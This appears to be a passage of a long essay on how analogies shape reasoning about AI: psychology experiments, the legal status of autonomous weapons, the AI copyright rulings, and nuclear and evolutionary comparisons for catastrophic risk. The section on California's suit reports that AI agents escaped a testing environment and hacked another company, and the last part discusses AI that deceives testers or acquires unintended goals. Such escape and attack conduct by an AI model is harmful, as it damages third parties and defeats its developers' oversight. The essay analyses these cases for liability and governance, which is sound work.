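More recent experiments have found weaker effects. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) gave people an explicit lesson, so their test is related to Gilovich's but does not replicate it. Participants in the first two studies read that the Second World War broke out either because the Allies had treated Germany harshly at Versailles or because they had appeased Hitler at Munich. They then read an invented news article in which the United States took a hard or a conciliatory line with Iran over its nuclear programme,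 and estimated how Iran would behave. Participants who applied the Munich lesson should expect a conciliatory line to turn out badly, and those who applied the Versailles lesson should expect a hard line to do so.

Overall, neither the 132 Belgian students nor the 392 British adults did this. Among participants who described themselves as less informed, predictions leaned towards the lesson, clearly in the first study but too weakly in the second to rule out chance. The better-informed British participants, if anything, leaned the other way. A third study, about the fight against Islamic State, reported an overall effect, but the averages in its text and its table show opposite effects. Across all four studies, the lesson shifted predictions by a tiny amount, about 0.08 standard deviations, and by 0.24 among people with relatively little knowledge.

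If knowledge protects people from a misleading lesson, that protection would plausibly be weakest when something is so new that few people know much about it. But the studies measured how informed people said they were, and all the events involved familiar things such as treaties and airstrikes.

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, found a larger effect on approval of a leader's decision. In three experiments, 4,444 Americans read about a foreign policy decision that a president either did or didn't justify with a historical analogy. On average, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the analogy. The analogy worked better than an appeal to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. So people may have been responding to a sensible-sounding reason rather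 than to the resemblance itself. Blair and colleagues also acknowledge that most earlier evidence pointed to weak effects or none.

### Comparisons for AI

There is less evidence than one might expect that calling an AI model a tool, a colleague or a weapon changes what the public wants governments to do about it, though many people who write about AI policy assume it does. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* covers dozens of studies, mainly from 2025, which mostly collect, sort or criticise metaphors. To test the assumption properly, researchers would tell some people, chosen at random, that an AI system is like an employee and others that it is like a product, then ask everyone who should pay when it does damage.

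In the largest study so far, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. They analysed 11,790 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. Over that period, the metaphors became 34 percent more human-like and 41 percent warmer. The metaphors also predicted attitudes. For example, people who called AI a thief trusted it less. Together, the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust.

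Contrary to the overview, this doesn't show that someone could manipulate trust through metaphors. Someone who already distrusts AI is likely to choose an unflattering metaphor, so the distrust could come first. Cheng and colleagues also measured trust and willingness to use AI, not views about regulation. Most of their respondents were probably thinking of chatbots, not the systems that now carry out a day's work without supervision.

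Cheng and colleagues also mention experiments on crime, which test policy views more directly. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a beast preying on a city favoured enforcement more than people who read about it as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor, and found no such effect, because reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in new experiments the following year. If a single word does shift opinion about crime, the shift is probably small and depends on the details, and it would be rash to assume more for AI.

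### The order in which experts see the cases

The students in most of these experiments had no training in moral reasoning. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, compared more than three hundred professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Everyone judged pairs of moral cases, in an order that varied from person to person. One pair involved a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it.

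The order of the cases changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also changed the principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. This is a serious problem for Paulo's model of casuistry, which relies on rules drawn from settled cases. Stating a rule doesn't make it reliable if the philosophers' support for it depended partly on which case they read first.

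Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that encouraging reflection didn't reduce the effect of order. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the scenario and different ways of describing it. This is close to what Jonsen asks casuists to do when they vary the circumstances of a case. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem, had expertise on the very issue, or thought they already had a stable opinion on it.

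In a later comparison, published in 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found slightly better results for the experts. They tested five known biases and found that specialists in ethics were subject to some of them, but in some cases a little less than laypeople.

An order effect is a shift in the average, and many of the philosophers would presumably have given the same answer either way. Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel reported in 2012 that order mainly affects judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only when a case they condemn comes first. Pushing someone in front of a trolley looks wrong in either order, but diverting the trolley looks worse to people who have just read about the push. This is somewhat reassuring for casuists, because the clearest condemnations are stable. But their usual procedure of starting with a flagrant wrong and moving towards doubtful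 cases may lead them to condemn an action that they would have allowed if they had considered it first.

Committees could easily check whether the order of the cases affects their verdicts. Half the members could read the cases in one order and half in the reverse order, and write down their verdicts before they talk. If the two halves disagree, the committee's verdict depends partly on the order.

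### Analogies as forecasts

None of the moral experiments can show who was right. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, avoided that problem in 2007 by asking experts to predict decisions that people had already made. They described eight real conflicts, disguised so the experts wouldn't recognise them, and listed several possible outcomes for each. Random guesses would have been right about 28 percent of the time.

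Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time. Others followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong called structured analogies. Each expert listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and said which of the possible outcomes it matched. An administrator then derived the forecast from these ratings, so experts couldn't override their own ratings. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts confer didn't improve accuracy.

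This is the best evidence that careful comparison beats unaided expertise, and the gain from 32 to 46 percent is useful. But the structured forecasts were still wrong more often than right, and Green and Armstrong were testing a method they had devised themselves on only eight conflicts. The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because experts weren't randomly assigned to have relevant experience. Those who had it may have known more about that kind of conflict in other ways, or the conflicts that reminded them of several others may have been easier to predict.

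The procedure combined several steps, so the experiment doesn't show which helped. None of these experiments isolates the effect of listing differences, for example, though every account of casuistry recommends it and it's hard to see how anyone could distinguish a case without it. The evidence is better for finding more than one case and for recording the comparison before drawing a conclusion.

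Role-playing is an alternative to analogy. In related work on disguised conflicts, Green had students act out the roles of the parties, and their decisions matched the real ones roughly 60 percent of the time. The students needed only a description of what each party wanted, with no precedent. This works because students can stand in tolerably well for managers or union leaders. They would be poor substitutes for an AI system, although people can sometimes test the system itself and observe what it does.

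### Puzzles with answers and risks without them

Gick and Holyoak already knew the solution to the tumour puzzle when they wrote the general's story, and they gave the story the same structure. The students only had to find a match that was certain to exist, but nobody can guarantee that any settled case matches a new technology.

The procedures that helped most also drew on the experimenters' knowledge of the answer. Catrambone and Holyoak knew that simultaneous arrival was the key to the tumour puzzle, so they asked students why it mattered that the soldiers arrived at the same moment, and they reworded the puzzle to bring out the same feature. Someone examining a new kind of risk would have to guess which features to ask about. Judges who compared oil with wild animals could have answered many detailed questions about rabbits and foxes without considering underground pressure.

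Comparing more cases may even make that sort of mistake more likely. According to Gentner and colleagues, comparison works by making the structure that examples share more noticeable. This helps a student when the shared structure contains the answer, but when the answer depends on something missing from all the examples, focusing on what they share could draw attention away from it. In all of the National Commission's worst cases, research looked like a burden on the people in it, an assumption that AIDS patients later overturned.

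The conflicts Green and Armstrong studied are a better guide to real decisions than the tumour puzzle, because the experts had to find their own comparisons and some of those were presumably poor. But disputes between employers and staff, or between neighbouring governments, are common, so an expert could have lived through one very like the target. The experts who did best had direct experience of a close analogy, and for a genuinely novel risk there may be no such experts.

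A test of how people handle novelty would have to include problems that none of the available cases fits, and score people on whether they notice. One of Gick and Holyoak's control groups came fairly close to this by accident. Ten students worked on the tumour puzzle, memorised an unrelated story about identical twins, then returned to the puzzle and were eventually given the suggestion that they use the story. One had solved the puzzle before reading the story, and the other nine never did. But the published score counts only correct solutions, so it doesn't show whether those nine decided the story was no help or tried to apply it anyway.

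## Which precedent governs a machine that acts on its own? Legal analysis

Judges have to decide disputes even when no earlier case is much like the new one, and they usually treat a new technology as a form of something older. Lawyers who study war have argued for more than a decade about which older thing an autonomous weapon most resembles.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) considers four analogies for autonomous weapons: weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals. Crootof defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets independently, using the information it gathers and limits people have programmed into it. A landmine doesn't qualify, because it only responds to a trigger. Most military drones in 2018 didn't qualify either, because a person still had to choose the target or approve the attack. The Israeli Harpy, which flies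 around looking for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, did qualify.

### Four comparisons

The obvious comparison is with other weapons. Treaties and custom forbid weapons that cause needless suffering, weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, and a few specific kinds, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently. States must also review each new weapon before their forces use it. These rules mainly concern a weapon's design and what it can do. The autonomous systems of 2018 complied because soldiers could use them without attacking civilians indiscriminately.

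This comparison understates the machine's capacity to act on its own. Reviewers assume that soldiers will use the weapon they approved, but a system that keeps learning in the field may turn into something they never examined. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular re-evaluation or a ban on learning in the field, and thinks all of these would probably need new rules. Criminal liability is also a problem, because a war crime requires intention or recklessness. If an officer deploys a system in good faith and it unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the law treats the deaths as an accident.

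Combatants also act on their own, so the law regulates how they behave. They must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. States train them in these rules and punish those who break them. If an autonomous weapon had to meet the same standard, deploying one in 2018 would have been unlawful, because most experts agreed that no machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian.

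Comparing an autonomous weapon to a soldier overstates the weapon's independence. An operator can switch the weapon to a mode that requires permission to fire, and an enemy might hack it and take complete control, neither of which is possible with a soldier. Military training also relies on the common sense and basic morality that recruits already have, whereas a program has only its code and training data. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed adding a second program that blocks the weapon from firing unless the legal conditions are met, but his approach assumes that programmers can provide for every situation in advance.

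Treating the machine as a combatant doesn't solve the hospital problem either. Commanders can be liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but they can't punish a machine, and Crootof thinks it would be unjust to convict them for acts they couldn't predict.

Like autonomous weapons, child soldiers can act unpredictably, and a young child may understand too little to be guilty of a war crime. Using child soldiers is a crime, so their commander should be liable for whatever they do. Applying the same law to autonomous weapons would ban them and leave no gap in accountability. But states banned the use of child soldiers mainly to protect children from war, and machines don't need that protection. The similarities are real, but they aren't relevant because they aren't the reason for the ban.

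Crootof thinks animals are in many ways the best comparison. A war dog acts on its own, can't learn the laws of war and can't commit a crime. In the Second World War, Soviet troops trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but they used their own diesel tanks for the training. German tanks ran on petrol, so on the battlefield the dogs went for the Soviet tanks, which smelled familiar. Any system trained on examples that differ from its real task can fail in a similar way.

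But hardly any law covers animals in war. Crootof finds a single reference to them in the treaties on armed conflict, a ban on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses. Under a principle that an international court stated in 1927, states may generally do whatever international law doesn't forbid. The comparison that fits best would therefore place few limits on states.

| | Ordinary weapon | Adult soldier | Child soldier | War dog | Autonomous weapon |
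|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts independently | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some modes |
| An operator or hacker can take full control | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can be guilty of a war crime | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| What the existing law provides | Rules on design and review | Rules on conduct, training and punishment | A ban on using them | Almost nothing | Disputed |

### Lawful as a weapon, unlawful as a soldier

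Crootof's central point is that deploying the same machine can be lawful if it is compared to a weapon and unlawful if it is compared to a combatant. The choice of comparison can therefore decide a case before anyone has examined it. Suppose a navy wants to use an autonomous system against enemy warships in a remote part of the ocean with no civilian shipping, but the system can't tell a warship from a ferry. Using it there is lawful if it counts as a weapon, because it will hit only military targets, but unlawful if it counts as a combatant, because combatants must be able to tell military targets from civilian ones themselves.

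The choice of comparison matters less in a crowded town. A commander who knowingly sent the same kind of system into a market would break the rules on targeting even if everyone agreed that it was only a weapon, since those rules also bind the people who use weapons. The choice therefore matters most when the question is whether autonomous weapons are unlawful as a class, or whether a crude one may be used where no civilians are present.

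If machines became better than soldiers at distinguishing fighters from civilians, the combatant comparison that opponents of autonomous weapons use would start to support deploying them. In 2012 Arkin thought that robots might be able to make that distinction within ten years, while another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, thought they never would.

Both sides of the debate over a ban already switch between treating the machines as weapons and treating them as combatants. Supporters treat them as combatants when they argue that robots can't follow the rules on targeting or show mercy, and as weapons when they argue that a ban could work because states have banned other weapons, such as blinding lasers. Opponents treat them as weapons when they argue that soldiers can use them lawfully, and as combatants when they add that a robot won't kill out of fatigue, anger or revenge. Crootof admits that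 she did the same in her earlier work.

Not all of this is inconsistent. Someone can reasonably want to ban an object because it would do a soldier's job badly. Crootof also accepts that the best comparison may change with the question. A self-driving truck may count as a vehicle when a court applies a speed limit, and as a driver or employee when the court decides who pays for a crash. But she asks for a reason why each comparison suits its question. Without one, people can pick whichever comparison gives the answer they want, as critics of casuistry have complained since Pascal.

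She also concedes that analogy lets lawyers apply most of the law of war to most new technologies, so new machines aren't left without law. She thinks existing weapons law can govern most of the autonomous weapons in use when she wrote, because soldiers used them in stable surroundings or with a person involved in each attack.

All four comparisons also suggest a single thing with a body, and Crootof thinks this limits what lawyers imagine. A future system might consist of many sensors, drones and boats controlled by a central program. Reviewers could approve each part separately without ever assessing what the parts do together. Some autonomous weapons are just software, which, unlike a dog or a soldier, can copy itself and spread.

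### New law or better use of the old

Crootof concludes that states need more rules on training and reviewing increasingly independent weapon systems, and on who is responsible for their accidents. She would make states strictly liable for the harm these weapons do, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Domestic courts already apply strict liability to dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. So even her new law would borrow from an older case, although states could debate the rule openly before adopting it.

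The legal scholar Michael Schmitt took the opposing view in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons. He argued that existing law already prohibits their unlawful use and that a system with poor judgment can still be lawful where there are few or no civilians, such as in a remote desert. A person remains responsible for deciding to use it there. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, likewise wants states to insist on strict compliance with the existing law of war instead of writing special rules for each new technology. His worry about special rules is sensible, since a treaty that describes today's machines may be out of date by the time states ratify it.

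Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, whom Crootof quotes, think that how well something on the battlefield performs according to the law matters more than whether it is a "who" or a "what". This avoids much of the argument about analogies, because at least part of a machine's performance can be tested. People would still have to agree on how well a machine must perform, and on whether one that performs well may kill without a person deciding on each attack.

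Defenders of existing law seem right about weapons whose behaviour their users can predict. An officer who knows what the Harpy will attack can decide where it is lawful to launch it. Their argument is much weaker for a system that learns in the field, because the officer no longer knows what it will attack. The two sides disagree less about accountability than they appear to. An ordinary missile that malfunctions and hits a hospital may also leave nobody to convict, so autonomous weapons didn't create the accountability gap, though they would widen it considerably if unexplained failures became common.

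Governments have not settled the dispute. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines, agreed in Geneva to have a group of government experts draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, but any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

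The outcome was weaker than an earlier proposal. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that in October a Peruvian ambassador suggested completing a "draft protocol" by 2028, which would have pointed towards a treaty.

The negotiations also continue under a treaty on weapons, which favours the weapon comparison over the other three. Crootof called this setting misleading in *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of her argument published in Just Security, and proposed a separate convention on "unconventional warfighters". A state's position in Geneva is poor evidence about which comparison fits, because governments building these weapons have an interest in finding that existing law is enough.

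### Is training a model like teaching a child?

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about an analogy in copyright cases in June 2025. Authors had sued Anthropic and Meta for copying their books without permission to train language models. Both companies relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying. To apply it, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

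In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer, and noted that nobody pays an author again each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own work. The authors complained that the model would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original works and doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition.

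Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison. He wrote that when it comes to market effects, teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Chhabria thought such a product could reduce sales of the books in its training data even if it never copied a sentence from them. He didn't expect large numbers of machine-written biographies to do much harm to Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but he thought they would affect lesser-known books about Johnson.

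The judges agreed about much else, including that training a model used the books for a very different purpose from the original one, which favours fair use. They disagreed about whether the number of competing works matters legally, not about whether a model can write faster than a child. The number is irrelevant, and the analogy with the schoolchildren holds, if copyright protects authors only from people who copy them, but the number may be decisive if copyright also protects the market that gives people a reason to write. So whether a difference of scale breaks an analogy depends on the purpose of the rule.

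Despite the disagreement, both companies won on training. Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but let a claim proceed over pirated copies the company had kept in a library. Anthropic later settled that claim for $1.5 billion. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its model was flooding their market, but he said other authors with better evidence would often win. Data on book sales could test his prediction, but not Alsup's view of what copyright is for.

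### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' actions, mainly an incident in July when AI agents left a testing environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The copyright cases concerned what people had done to build a model, whereas this suit is an early test of how far existing law covers harm that nobody told a machine to cause.

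Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports two legal theories. The first is unfair competition. California law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards while testing dangerous models without adequate protection. The deception claim is not especially new, because a court can compare what the company said with what it did, just as it could if a chemical company had lied about its storage tanks. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to change the company's practices.

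His other theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares. The standard examples are blocking a road and filling a neighbourhood with fumes. Courts disagree about how far to extend it. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. Bonta has to persuade a court that exposing computer networks to escaped agents is more like releasing fumes or promoting lead paint than like an ordinary failure of computer security.

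California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also writes that the models "do not behave predictably". The two quoted claims can both be true, because OpenAI might have been unable to predict which company its agents would attack, or how, but still had good reason to expect them to attack someone if they got out.

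The law of dangerous animals works in much the same way. Under an old common-law rule, the owner of a dog known to bite is liable when it bites again, even though nobody could have predicted whom it would bite. Plenty of civil law therefore supports comparing autonomous machines to animals, although almost none of the law of war does.

Bonta's theory therefore assumes that a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event, and that OpenAI had enough warning. He alleges that the company had publicised the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those 80 incidents will matter, because any that happened after July can't show what OpenAI knew then. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking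 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply may show that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describes a company that made a bad decision about testing. Described that way, the case is hardly novel, because it resembles any experiment with something dangerous in a weak container. This seems a fair way to assign blame, but it leaves out what is new about the agents, which is where an engineer who wants to contain the next ones would have to start.

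The argument from foreseeability is strongest after several similar incidents and weakest for the first harm of its kind. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by nonprofits against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, tries to get around this weakness by using the companies' own warnings, including ones about human extinction, as evidence that they know the dangers. But a warning that AI might end the world gives an engineer little idea of which precaution to take. If courts treat such general warnings as proof of foreseeability, companies will also have a reason to stop publishing them.

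Juries may be less exacting about foreseeability. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may regard even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. That is quite likely, because people easily see past events as predictable.

### If the company was careful

Other legal comparisons could lead to a different result on the same facts. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes a suit that treats ChatGPT as both a product subject to liability and a public nuisance. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, prefers the law on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting, because he thinks some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do.

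Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still escape and damage a hospital's computers. In a negligence case, the hospital would probably get nothing, because the developer was careful. In a product liability case, it might win by showing that a safer design was available. If a court treats running the agents as an ultrahazardous activity, the developer pays even though it was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks three changes to liability law would make companies answer for what their systems do.

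Strict liability spares the court from deciding exactly what the developer should have foreseen. It also gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that nobody else knows about. But a company can pay only what it and its insurers have. The nonprofits' complaint cites a statement by Anthropic to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability for a disaster of that size may deter a company little more than the threat of bankruptcy would.

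A system can also fit an existing legal category and still be dangerous. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot was a lawful weapon with a long record of use, and lawyers could easily say which rules applied to it. But its software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and it was up to engineers and testers to find that fault. The work would be divided the same way if Bonta wins. A judge can order OpenAI to test its agents in a secure environment, but people who understand the agents will have to determine whether a given environment can contain them.

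## Nuclear weapons, evolution and other comparisons for catastrophic AI risk

A judge can wait for someone to bring a dispute, but people who fear that AI might kill millions or take control of the future away from humans want to act before either happens. Many of them look for guidance in the history of other dangers, especially nuclear weapons, or in human evolution.

### Lessons from nuclear history

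Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She searched scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of those she selected. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and recommended something for AI. This is a sensible way to collect lessons, but it leaves out critics who dismiss the comparison without drawing a lesson from it, so the review can't show how many researchers find the comparison useful.

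Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

- how a transformative technology emerges and how people first try to control it;
- rivalry and security between states;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a country.

Researchers who study the early nuclear years draw different lessons about secrecy. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace judged that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it at the end. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can itself damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.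 All of them could be right, but a government deciding whether to classify AI research would still have to work out which lesson applied.

Other researchers borrow from nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so neither had a good reason to strike first. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar balance for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If each state could sabotage its rival's most advanced project, the threat might deter both from racing ahead alone. But this works only if states notice in time that a rival's project has become dangerous. That could be harder than recognizing a missile launch, because a training run about to produce a superintelligence might look like any other.

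The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is a frequent model for international AI institutions. Most works that discuss it also stress its limits as a model. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is much harder to find and changes quickly. Several researchers therefore suggest tracking advanced computer chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues, who developed this idea in detail, note that it has limits too. Chips give off no radiation, and once someone releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can run the model without training their own.

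Proposals for domestic regulation may transfer best, because they don't depend on AI resembling a bomb. Nuclear regulators make operators show that certain risks are below a set limit, and Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. But AI risk is harder to measure. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves fail, while developers have no comparable figures for how often a new model will deceive its testers.

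### What a comparison can do without a close match

The works Hatz reviewed concede large differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are one kind of weapon, AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also changes faster, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has led governments to agree on how dangerous it is.

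Hatz argues that these differences matter less than critics think, because researchers often look to nuclear history for something other than a policy to copy. They can draw concepts, warnings and policy ideas from it, and she holds that none of these requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

She is right about concepts. Someone who borrows the idea of deterrence can ask whether its conditions hold for AI, and learns something even if the answer is no. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of commercial innovation. In their model, spending on safety could raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner, a possibility worth checking whether or not AI is like a warhead.

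Policy ideas don't need a close match either. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz thinks people can more easily discuss equally bold plans for AI because statesmen once took this one seriously. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the AI plans would work.

Warnings are harder to defend. Sometimes the warning comes from a difference between the cases, as when researchers conclude that an agency built to inspect uranium would struggle to inspect software. But that conclusion rests on knowledge of software, and they could have reached it without nuclear history. Other warnings require as close a match between the cases as positive lessons do. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American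 dominance, and they infer that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. This follows only if today's governments would react as Stalin's did. Zaidi and Dafoe also list other causes of the plan's failure, including early Cold War tensions and American domestic politics, and acknowledge the problem of learning from a single case.

### Fifty-five things AI is like

Nuclear weapons have plenty of competition. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 analogies for AI and grouped them by the aspect of AI they describe:

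- what it is, such as a brain, an alien or a trick;
- how it works, such as an evolutionary process or a very powerful autocomplete;
- how people relate to it, such as a tool, an animal or a slave;
- what people use it for, such as an adviser, a weapon or the new electricity;
- its side effects, such as pollution or a global catastrophe.

Maas thinks analogies influence policy at five stages. They affect what engineers and investors choose to build, which researchers study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislators and courts respond. At the building stage, he cites a claim that engineers kept believing in electric cars in the early 2000s partly because people had begun to call them computers on wheels. In court, artists suing the makers of image generators described the models as sophisticated collage tools, which implies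 copying. Others replied that a model is more like an inspector who measures a painting without copying it.

His examples show how a metaphor could matter at each stage, but not how much. In the early 1950s, Soviet officials condemned cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist philosophers rejected the comparison of people to machines. Soviet researchers later put less effort into thinking machines than Americans did. Rejecting the comparison may have contributed to this, but so may the government's punishment of scientists for views it opposed.

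Maas's view that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, is reasonable when the purpose is to name something or start a discussion. But people also use these comparisons to predict what AI systems will do, and those predictions can be wrong.

### Barnett's complaint

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, objected to that use. He collected ten comparisons from well-known people, including Stuart Russell's to a superior alien species and Geoffrey Hinton's to a nuclear war that everybody loses. He accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea, but complains that people mistake them for arguments and come away with "the false impression of a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has such a model.

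He also thinks people choose comparisons to fit their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, since people raise those too and they rarely attack their owners. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a friendly-seeming AI could be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that this is likely.

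Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI would probably be disastrous, compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it didn't produce people who care about spreading their genes above all else. Training an AI to pursue a goal might likewise produce an AI that wants something else. Barnett also questions this comparison, asking why we shouldn't instead compare training to what a person learns in one lifetime. He cites Quintin Pope's objection that AI developers train a system in one setting and then use the same system in another, whereas people today aren't Stone Age people moved to a new setting, because each of us learns afresh in the modern world.

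Pope's objection defeats the version of the argument that relies on a change of setting, but not the more modest point that a process which selects for one thing can produce creatures that want another. The same could happen with AI, but showing that it probably will requires knowing more about how training works.

Some of Barnett's readers defended analogies. The commenter RobertM said they quickly show where two people's assumptions differ. Another, skluug, thought them good for communicating with the public but not for deep understanding. Chris Leong thought most people need something concrete to hold on to, and suggested that writers pair their preferred analogy with a plausible rival and explain why theirs is better. This is close to Strong's advice to casuists to use at least two settled cases. Leong also defended the chimpanzee analogy. He argued that many people assume an AI will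 turn out well if its developers treat it as good parents treat a child, and that the analogy shows upbringing isn't everything. Barnett replied that he saw no strong evidence that AI systems resemble chimpanzees in this way.

Only David Manheim's reply directly addressed whether analogies are evidence. He argued that Barnett has nothing better to offer, because the systems that worry people don't exist yet and nobody has a working theory of how even current models think. Barnett had described his own expectation, that developers will shape AI systems to fit into human society, as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim answered that this also rests on intuition, and that an analogy at least lets readers see what the argument is. He is right about that, but a weak analogy is still weak evidence when no better method is available, so someone who has neither a model nor a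 close comparison should be less confident.

### An illustration of selective choice

An example with invented numbers shows how much the selection of comparisons matters. A writer who wants to argue that AI will turn against people considers ten independent comparisons, each with a 30 percent chance of favouring that conclusion whether or not it is true. The chance that none favours it is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so the writer has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If each comparison also has a 30 percent chance of favouring the opposite conclusion, an opponent is just as likely to find one.

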